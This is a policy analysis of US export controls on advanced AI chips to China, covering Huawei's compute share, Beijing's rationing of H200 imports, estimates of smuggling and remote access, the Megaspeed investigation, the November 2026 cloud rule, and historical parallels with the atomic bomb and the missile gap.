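In the median case, Huawei's share is half as large in each year. The share falls in both cases because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. McGuire used each company's published plans, which show Nvidia's best chip becoming 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027. Huawei's plans for 2026 include chips with a lower TPP than the 910C.

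A rough calculation shows where the 5 per cent comes from. About 80 per cent of Nvidia's 4.5 million chips in 2025, or 3.6 million, were Blackwells. If each was as powerful as five 910Cs, together they equalled 18 million 910Cs. The other 900,000 were older chips of the H200's generation, each about 1.2 times as powerful as a 910C, which adds 1.1 million. Huawei's 800,000 chips are 4.2 per cent of Nvidia's total. McGuire's exact figure is 5.3 per cent, probably because not every Blackwell is as powerful as the best one.

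McGuire made several assumptions that favour Huawei. He used manufacturers' advertised performance, although Huawei's chips are less reliable, and assumed Nvidia would grow more slowly than it just had. He left out other chipmakers, but including them would probably widen the American lead, because Google alone added about a third to Nvidia's total. His high case for 2025 was also very close to IDC's count. Even if Huawei had made twice that many chips, its share would have been only about 11 per cent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on settling the dispute over production.

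Huawei looks much more important within China than when its compute output is compared with Nvidia's worldwide production. According to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, IDC counted about 4 million AI cards shipped in China in 2025. Huawei supplied about 20 per cent of them, all Chinese makers together 41 per cent, and Nvidia 55 per cent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its share had fallen to zero, but he may have meant its share later in the year, or of a narrower range of chips.

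McGuire's 5 per cent figure is more useful to an official who wants to limit China's total compute, while the share of the Chinese market is more useful to one who wants to stop Huawei from becoming the standard supplier there. A benchmark of one CloudMatrix shows that Huawei can build a competitive product, but not whether it can build enough of them to matter for either goal.

### Would Beijing let companies buy the chips?

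Nvidia could take customers from Huawei only if the Chinese government let them buy its chips. That was in doubt because in August 2025 Beijing had told companies to stop buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, over security concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that about 700,000 of these chips were left unused. As officials weighed the H200 decision, Huang said he had no idea whether China would accept the chip. Trump, however, wrote that President Xi Jinping had responded positively.

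The administration began to doubt its own forecast almost at once. On 12 December David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in an interview that China was "rejecting our chips". Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* quotes him as saying that the plan had been to take market share from Huawei by selling "lagging" chips, and that the Chinese government had figured this out. Sacks was relying on a news article he had seen that day, and Beijing had not publicly accepted or rejected the H200, so his remarks are better evidence of what the administration had hoped for than of what China would do.

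In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach describe the debate in Chinese state media and policy commentary. Supporters of buying the H200 argued that Chinese companies had the engineers and ideas they needed but too little compute, which slowed both training and the spread of AI through the economy. They said that without the best available chips, China would fall further behind the United States.

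Opponents worried that Washington could cut off supplies again, as it had with the H20 in April 2025. They also feared that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those companies needed sales and practical experience. Some said American chips might contain hidden means of surveillance or remote shutdown, which Nvidia denied.

Opponents also objected that buyers would become dependent on CUDA, which was one of the main benefits Washington expected from the sale. The more likely the plan was to work, the more reason Beijing had to prevent it. American officials could have worked this out without secret information, and they made it easier for Beijing by explaining the plan to journalists. Commentary in state media doesn't always reflect what leaders will decide, but in this case it was a better guide to Beijing's response than the hope that China would buy the chips.

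Beijing restricted purchases of the chips but did not ban them outright. Regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) mentions a proposal to make companies buy a fixed proportion of Chinese chips with every H200. Wang and Delach report that China authorised 400,000 H200s for three companies early in 2026. A report in July said total approvals would likely be below 200,000, so either the earlier number was wrong or Beijing had become stricter.

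According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Chinese officials were prepared to let companies train models on H200s but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models. This policy gives China some of the benefit of the American chips in training, where they are most useful, while keeping much of the market for Huawei and other local firms, which is close to the opposite of what the White House intended.

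Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow. Sacks was therefore wrong to speak of China as a single buyer, because the government was rationing chips that Chinese companies wanted.

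Some opponents of the sale also misjudged China's intentions. McGuire thought its refusal of American chips was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and Patel and colleagues expected China to reverse the policy once Huawei ran out of memory. China relaxed its position in mid-2026, but months later it was still withholding approval for large imports.

### From licences to the halt in shipments

The January rule mostly protected American customers. Exporters had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them. BIS also kept its presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned data centres outside China and Macau. In early February the State Department slowed the process further by pushing for tighter conditions, so the US government was partly responsible for the lack of early sales.

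By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested in 21 licence applications. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) gives these figures from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. The figures cover both the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Tencent received permission for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

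The Pentagon lists all four as companies with links to the Chinese military. McGuire called it "astonishing" that they accounted for more than 30 per cent of the approved chips, and doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the risks. The criticism is less straightforward because only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the licences, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Pentagon had added the other three in February and quickly withdrawn the listing, then restored it in June. BIS seems to have approved fewer chips than requested in at least one case, since Alibaba had asked for about 950,000.

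If every approved chip had been an H200 and had reached China, together they would have matched the processing performance of about 1.1 million 910Cs, more than Huawei shipped in 2025. But in May, about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 and none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Kessler told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few.

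Nvidia's sales of licensed H200-generation chips in China then grew to a reported $2.4 billion in the three months to late October, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. The share had been below 1 per cent in the previous quarter, when China first allowed sales, so the two quarters together brought in less than about $3.5 billion. At $30,000 per chip, that would be fewer than 120,000 chips. Their combined processing performance would be less than a fifth of that of Huawei's 2025 shipments, assuming those were all 910Cs.

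In early November, two people familiar with the matter told CNA's source that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter mainland China. At the same price, they would be worth $18 billion. Unless one of the figures is wrong, Nvidia can't have recorded most of them as sales to China. Either way, far more chips seem to have been waiting for Beijing's approval than had already entered with it.

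On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped the shipments, including those Washington had already approved. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that interim chief executive Colette Kress gave no reason. Huang, the leading advocate of selling to China, had left the company the week before amid a scandal that drew attention to its Chinese business. The US government had also just restricted remote access to chips in other countries. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said days later that the government needed no further restrictions on the older chips, so there is no sign that a new estimate of Huawei's strength caused the halt.

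### Which facts could have changed the decision?

A better estimate of Huawei's production would have mattered most to an official who wanted to limit China's compute. Selling H200s would add relatively little to China's supply if Huawei could make millions of 910Cs, but would increase it greatly if Huawei could make only a few hundred thousand. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s sold in 2026 would have nearly twice the processing performance of all the chips Huawei would make that year under his high estimate, even if they were all 910Cs. An official who wanted to limit China's compute and trusted the memory figures should have opposed the sale or asked for a low limit on it.

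Estimates of Huawei's chips could hardly have changed the choice of an official who mainly wanted Chinese developers to stay with CUDA. That official had a reason to sell whether Huawei was strong, which made it urgent to compete, or weak, which made it easier to win customers. Someone who valued the 25 per cent fee or better trade relations had even less reason to care how many chips Huawei made. Bloomberg's anonymous source within the administration says the comparison with Huawei led Trump to his conclusion, but we can't tell from that account how he would have decided without it.

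The rule that followed also did not formally use production estimates. Its volume limit depends on American sales, and its performance limits were set just high enough to include the H200 and the MI325X. BIS could still consider Huawei's output when it reviewed each application, but the published conditions did not require it to.

A better forecast of Beijing's response might have changed more, though less than it first appears. If officials had expected a complete refusal, they would have seen little benefit in approving the H200, but also little danger, since the chips would not have arrived. A forecast that Beijing would ration imports would have been more useful. Officials would have seen that China could get H200s for training without giving up much of Huawei's market, and they could have bargained for wider access before announcing the approval. Beijing's treatment of the H20 and the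 arguments in Chinese state media were already public, so officials needed to give that evidence more weight rather than collect more.

In July 2025, Moolenaar proposed export limits set just above the best chip China could make at scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. This policy would have depended directly on estimates of Huawei's chips. BIS would have had to decide how many chips count as "at scale" and whether to compare single chips or whole systems. The second decision would have mattered because Huawei had caught up with Nvidia in the performance of one system before the H200 decision, but did not plan to release a chip that exceeded the H200 until the Ascend 960 in late 2027.

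## How do governments find out where restricted chips are used?

An export limit constrains a rival only if the chips stay with buyers the government has approved. To check this, governments mostly rely on sellers' records, customs data and visits to data centres. These sources leave little doubt that large quantities of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, but the most detailed public estimate ranges from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. Even less is known about Chinese companies that rent restricted chips in other countries, a practice that US rules did not explicitly cover until November 2026.

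### How do the chips get there?

Smuggling often begins with a false statement about the buyer. The Wire China describes a court case in which Hao Global bought 60 boards, each holding up to eight H100 chips, from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. Lenovo's compliance staff were told that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Hong Kong by way of Singapore. Comparing Lenovo's record of the promised user with the courier's record of the destination would have revealed the contradiction.

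A front company makes a false buyer more convincing. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors in Florida accused two men of using a fake property company in Tampa to send Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The prosecutors told the court that 400 A100s went to China this way in about three months. Investigators can identify such a firm from company registers and bank transfers, since a property business has little use for hundreds of AI chips.

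In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men over servers that an intermediary had bought for about $2.5 billion. They allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025, and that the men showed inspectors replica servers. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns that the $2.5 billion covers everything the intermediary bought and should not be confused with the amount allegedly sent to China. The defendants have not been convicted.

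Chips that cross borders also leave customs records. The American non-profit C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that it says went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* lists warning signs such as missing weights and suspiciously round values. C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), buyers often put the chips in large orders with many other products, which makes them harder to notice.

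National trade figures can reveal larger flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because importing countries usually record where goods were made and exporting countries record where they think the goods are going, so their figures often differ even without smuggling.

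Remote access to chips abroad leaves no customs record in China, because only data crosses the border. In The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), the investor Stephen Wu told AFP that American controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". The evidence is in rental contracts, invoices and access logs that belong to a data centre in a third country. Travel sometimes provides evidence too. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, and Fortune (2025) says Malaysia's government began checking the report.

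A published model may contain evidence of the chips its developer used. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the weights of Chinese open-weight models and concluded that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 bear traces of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. But the weights can't show where the chips were. Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the developers may have rented the chips abroad without breaking any export rule.

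### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Most public estimates of chip smuggling start from known cases and allow for undetected ones. CNAS (2025) did this for 2024, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) did it for the whole period to the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that SemiAnalysis used its own model of where chips end up. The Institute for Progress, a think tank quoted in Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), assumed a percentage.

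| Source | Period | Smuggled to China | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median about 140,000 | Extrapolation from known cases |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% range); median 660,000 | Known cases, adjusted for undetected smuggling |
| SemiAnalysis | Recent years | More than 1.5 gigawatts of hardware | Private model of production and destinations |
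| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 276,000 chips | Assumes 4% of planned US production |

Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and press investigations of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had been diverted or gone missing. A simplified version of its problem, which ignores missing chips that never reached China, is:

total smuggled = amount detected ÷ share of smuggling detected

The total is about 600,000 if investigators have detected half of the smuggling, and 1.5 million if they have detected a fifth. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the share detected, which nobody can observe. The low end of Epoch AI's range is close to what the total would be if investigators had found everything.

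The 300,000 chips detected would equal roughly a quarter of what China got from lawful imports and its own factories, which implies those sources supplied about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's compute at the bottom of the range and more than half at the top. This matters to an official deciding whether to spend more on enforcement.

SemiAnalysis's figure is harder to use because the firm has not published a chip count. Tom's Hardware divides 1.5 gigawatts by the rated power of a single chip, which gives 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. But the servers around the chips also use power. At 1,250 watts per H100, roughly the rate implied by Sastry and colleagues' figure for a large cluster, 1.5 gigawatts would supply only 1.2 million chips.

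Estimates of remote access are much less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts Chinese companies' use at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling based on the compute that American AI companies don't rent, so actual use is probably well below it. Even so, an agency that wants to know how much compute China can use may learn more by studying cloud rentals than by refining its estimate of smuggling.

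ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including remote access. Two independent methods, one counting the supply of chips and the other working back from the compute Chinese models need, both gave about this total. Their agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims only to be within an order of magnitude.

### What did officials know about Megaspeed?

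Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported in 2025 that its Malaysian subsidiary had quickly acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. The products went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which was not necessarily illegal. American officials suspected Megaspeed of also sending some chips on to China. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Prosecutors have not announced any charges against it.

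The Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of their investigation on 16 November 2026, which The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises. With later events added, the record is:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
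| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean police visit Megaspeed and interview its chief executive; Nvidia puts the company on its "no sell" list |
| Date not given | The Justice Department takes over the criminal investigation |
| 13 November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complains publicly that Commerce has not blacklisted Megaspeed |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

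Commerce therefore had reason to suspect the company about two years before restricting it. Nvidia acted much sooner. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

But when Nvidia privately refuses a buyer, other sellers get no warning. Server makers and resellers check the public Entity List, and would not have found Megaspeed there. McGuire says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a partisan commentary. The departments' statement doesn't address this claim. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites Bloomberg's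 finding that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. That figure includes lawful purchases and doesn't separate out purchases made after Nvidia's refusal, so it can't show the effect of the delay.

Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce controlled the decision. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, replied that nobody had deliberately delayed the case and that Commerce had referred it to the Justice Department about a year and a half earlier. Prosecutors may have wanted to avoid alerting a suspect, although Megaspeed had known of the investigation since the visit in June 2025. Commerce added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*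 (2026). A general halt in listings may explain the delay better than anything specific to Megaspeed.

Commerce had both the evidence and the power to act on it, and a listing requires much less than a conviction, so a simple lack of information doesn't seem to explain the delay. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" of diversion. It would be useful to know what evidence of that risk BIS had in November 2026 that it lacked in mid-2025. Alibaba, which owns one of the listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, says that Apex was included in error and has never diverted restricted chips.

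The listing may also have less effect than it seems. McGuire noted that it lacks a designation that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods, which matters because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports, however, that another rule already covers advanced chips made abroad, and that Megaspeed's licence applications now face a presumption of denial. That seems right for the most powerful chips, but weaker ones are less clearly covered.

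Two House committees questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and general counsel Tim Teter behind closed doors on December 1 and 2, and lawmakers told reporters that Teter had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). At a public Senate hearing on December 3, Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He attributed the problem to "our customers' customers' customer" and said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating.

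In November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company had found "no diversion". Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports his explanation that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. A seller that can't trace chips beyond its first customer can honestly report no diversion, so such a statement is weak evidence unless the seller also says what it was able to inspect. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who could explain the delay in listing Megaspeed, is due to testify on 17 December. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* says the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear.

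### What does the November 2026 rule require?

BIS released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The National Law Review (2026) converts the threshold into chips:

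12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 TPP per H100 = 757.96

The limit is therefore 757 H100s, or 333 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000 each. Running at 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, 757 H100s would take a little over a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A Chinese developer that stayed below the threshold could still serve customers or run experiments, but would struggle to train a frontier model.

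A seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether companies in the restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. The duty can extend to the customers of the data centre's customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it covers a data centre whose non-Chinese client trains models for a Chinese company.

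The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, which has a separate exemption. Companies with American headquarters don't need a licence for the five countries if the parties to the sale report it every month. According to a second article in The National Law Review (2026), the reports must include the parties and their parent companies, the final destination and users, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date.

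Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define "significant volume", and that applying by that date is not enough.

### What will the rule reveal, and what will it miss?

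The rule gives BIS information even when BIS approves every sale. In an invented example, Malaysia's customs service records 100,000 restricted chips arriving in three months. American companies report 60,000 of them and BIS has licensed another 25,000, so investigators have 15,000 left to explain. BIS could not calculate that remainder without the reports and licences. The February deadline should also produce the first official list of data centres that serve large Chinese customers.

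Some companies will have reason to stay off that list. BIS now says that a 2023 rule always barred unlicensed exports to a data centre if a restricted company used more than half of its compute. Holland & Knight report that BIS wants companies that broke this rule to disclose it voluntarily. An operator that applies for a licence may draw attention to years of past violations. BIS would probably learn more if it promised leniency to those who report before the deadline, though this would also let some offenders off lightly.

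The threshold leaves gaps. Chinese customers can rent chips in the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. They can also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear whether an operator must add together the compute it provides to separate restricted customers, so two operators with identical businesses might report different totals. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the operator files a report, but the same chips could train a language model when nobody is checking.

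Smugglers can avoid the five named countries too. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging unauthorised exports of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, 74 of which reached China. The paperwork allegedly gave the destination as Japan, which is not one of the five. If each server held eight chips, those 74 had a combined TPP of about 32 million, more than twice the new threshold. Similarly, the monthly reports describe each transaction when it happens and don't track a server that someone moves the next year.

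A court could also weaken the rule. BIS had advised that export regulations don't cover the service of providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill that would let it regulate that service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS had thought it needed a change in the law. According to Global Times, China's commerce ministry objects that the restrictions interfere with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies.

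### How much proof would lead to tighter controls?

On 29 November Hassett said that controls would have to be "tightened up" if some of the latest chips had reached "bad hands", directly or through data centres. The Straits Times' *US to tighten controls if chips reached China* notes that he did not confirm that any had. Bloomberg had reported that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre with links to a former Megaspeed executive.

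Hassett didn't say who would have to confirm this, or how. If officials only have to believe that restricted chips have reached China, the condition may already be met. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNN that "it appears" China had access to advanced chips. But he based this on an indictment, which requires only probable cause, and Cybernews' *US intel chief says Americans should be “proud” China gained access* adds that he didn't specify the models, quantities or recipients. Testifying four days after Hassett's remarks, Huang went further and admitted that smuggling happens, but he too gave no model or number.

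If confirmation requires a conviction, it could take years. The two departments say they have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, but each trial would concern specific shipments and might never establish what is in a particular building in Shanghai. American inspectors can't enter that building without China's consent. Hassett said the current chips will soon be outdated, so proof from a long trial might come too late to matter.

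The right standard of proof depends on what each mistake would cost. A government should tighten its controls when the probability of serious diversion is above:

loss from tightening needlessly ÷ (loss from tightening needlessly + loss from failing to tighten when needed)

In the earlier chip example, this threshold was 0.2. Waiting until officials are 95 per cent sure makes sense only if needless tightening is 19 times as harmful as a missed diversion. That might be true of a total ban on exports to Southeast Asia, but it is very unlikely to be true of an extra inspection or a reporting duty. The administration issued the November rule two weeks before Hassett spoke, without waiting for the confirmation he described.

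### Would location checks, inspectors or data-centre reports work better?

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal must go out and back, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a computer in Singapore. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is than at proving that it is in China.

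Sending the messages costs little. Most of the cost would come from protecting the secret key that identifies each chip, running the trusted computers and investigating chips that stop responding. The check also cannot detect remote access, because a chip in Malaysia passes even if a customer in Shenzhen is using it.

The bipartisan Chip Security Act is the main proposal in Congress to require location checks. Nvidia says it has already deployed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, which weakens any claim that tracking is impractical. But smugglers won't run tracking software voluntarily, so its effectiveness depends largely on whether a chip's owner can switch it off. Foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that reports its location to an American company or agency, as Beijing's objections to the H20 suggest.

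Inspectors can find things that a signal can't, such as an empty room or a suspicious owner. Associated Press' *US Effort to Curb China's and Russia's Access to Advanced Computer Chips* (2024), which describes a Senate investigation, reports that BIS had only 11 export control officers to carry out checks abroad and lacked Chinese speakers. Its annual budget was about $191 million, roughly unchanged since 2010 after inflation. Those figures are two years old. The alleged $510 million diversion in spring 2025 was worth more than two and a half times that budget. Assuming $500,000 per officer, another 100 officers would cost $50 million a year, about a tenth of what prosecutors say one group diverted in a few weeks.

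More visits will not help much if smugglers know when to expect them. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites an investigation which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. Inspectors could counter this by arriving unannounced and making a random sample of servers run a test calculation. If 10 per cent of the servers were fakes, testing 22 would expose at least one fake about 90 per cent of the time. But the host country has to agree. Singapore's police joined the visit to Megaspeed, but RedState reports that Singaporean authorities later complained of limited American help in tracing servers. A country that gets little in return may be less willing to cooperate next time.

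Regular reports from data centres would do most to show governments who uses restricted chips remotely. ChinaTalk argues that the US government should require cloud companies to identify their customers, even if it doesn't intend to block them, because otherwise it can't tell how China uses American compute. The operators would bear most of the cost. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects them to need new ways to measure total processing performance across all their customers, and new contracts that require those customers to disclose their own clients. Even an honest operator that knows who is paying for the chips may not know who benefits from the model running on them.

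The US government could begin by requiring American cloud providers to report each quarter how much of their compute Chinese-owned customers use, including in data centres inside the United States. Large US cloud providers own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, so their records would cover much of the world's rented compute. The requirement would need no inspectors abroad and could reveal far more about how much compute China rents than the November rule could.

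## Does fear of a rival's programme make governments build what they otherwise would not?

Governments can change export controls fairly easily if the facts turn out to be different from what they believed, but a capability programme is harder to stop, because its sponsors may have built most of it by the time they learn more about the rival. In the two best-known examples, fear of a rival helped to start the American atomic bomb project of the 1940s and to enlarge the American missile build-up of the 1960s. American leaders kept building in both cases after they learned that the rival was far behind.

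### The German bomb

Scientists in Germany were the first to split uranium, in 1938, and leading physicists such as Werner Heisenberg stayed to work under the Nazis. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, many people believed Germany might be two years ahead in developing an atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein and other refugees from Europe pressed the American and British governments to act.

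On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, when the US project was moving from research to production. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that June that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. Compton had no access to intelligence on the German work. He assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did and that their government would act on it.

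Compton was right that German physicists saw the same possibilities, but he was wrong about their government. The physicists thought a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project would probably fail, and they never built the industry it would have needed. Compton had misjudged a government's decision, which is also the hardest thing to learn about China's AI plans. He had a reason to believe the worst, since a German lead was a good argument for speeding up his own work. Wellerstein still considers the fear reasonable until 1942, because the two projects had been at a similar stage.

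Better information came first from Britain, which had a spy in Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud. British intelligence could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and it saw no sign of large factories. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final. Before he disregarded the danger, he wanted an explanation for the reports that Germany had enough raw material and for its scientists' early interest.

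A simple rule shows why Groves was so hard to convince. A government should continue a programme if:

probability that the rival is close × loss that the programme would prevent > cost of finishing the programme

Suppose the loss from facing a German bomb without an American one was 100 times the cost of the whole project. The project was then worth running if the probability that Germany had a serious project was above 1 per cent. Suppose also that Groves started at 50 per cent, and that the British evidence was ten times as likely if Germany had no serious project as if it had one. His probability would fall to 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 per cent, so he should continue. A second, independent source of the same strength would reduce it to 1 ÷ 101, just below the threshold. But if he had spent four-fifths of the money by then, only the last fifth would count as a cost of continuing. The threshold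 would have fallen to 0.2 per cent, and the two sources together would no longer justify stopping.

These figures are invented, but they show that a careful planner can rationally ignore good intelligence, and that the same intelligence is worth less the later it arrives. Wellerstein also offers a less flattering explanation, that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves because it could justify almost anything.

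The strongest evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out what German researchers had done. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in research on reactors. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes a passage in which Goudsmit, years later, called this evidence irrefutable and pointed out that he had found it eight months before the first American test. At the time, however, Goudsmit wanted further confirmation, according to Wellerstein, and Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies had seized the German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945.

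The project did not slow down at any of these points, but its purpose changed from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, which had no bomb. The change had begun before Alsos reached Strasbourg. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany, but by June he described the race in the past tense. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear there was no race.

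Fear of Germany probably explains why the United States started work on the atomic bomb so early and spent so much on it. Without that fear, the bomb might not have been ready before the war ended, though nobody can test that. Fear of Germany does not explain why work continued in the project's last year, when its leaders had found another use for the bomb.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a few weeks later. That December, American intelligence officials wrote in a special estimate that the Soviet ICBM programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash programme. A CIA essay (1975) attributes the years of argument that followed to an enormous gap in information. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird, 2013) points out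 that the United States had few well-placed human sources in the Soviet Union, and its early efforts to collect intelligence by other means were poor.

At the height of the scare, analysts estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 ICBMs in the early 1960s. Air Force intelligence thought the Soviets already had a very large number of launch sites in use or under construction. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles.

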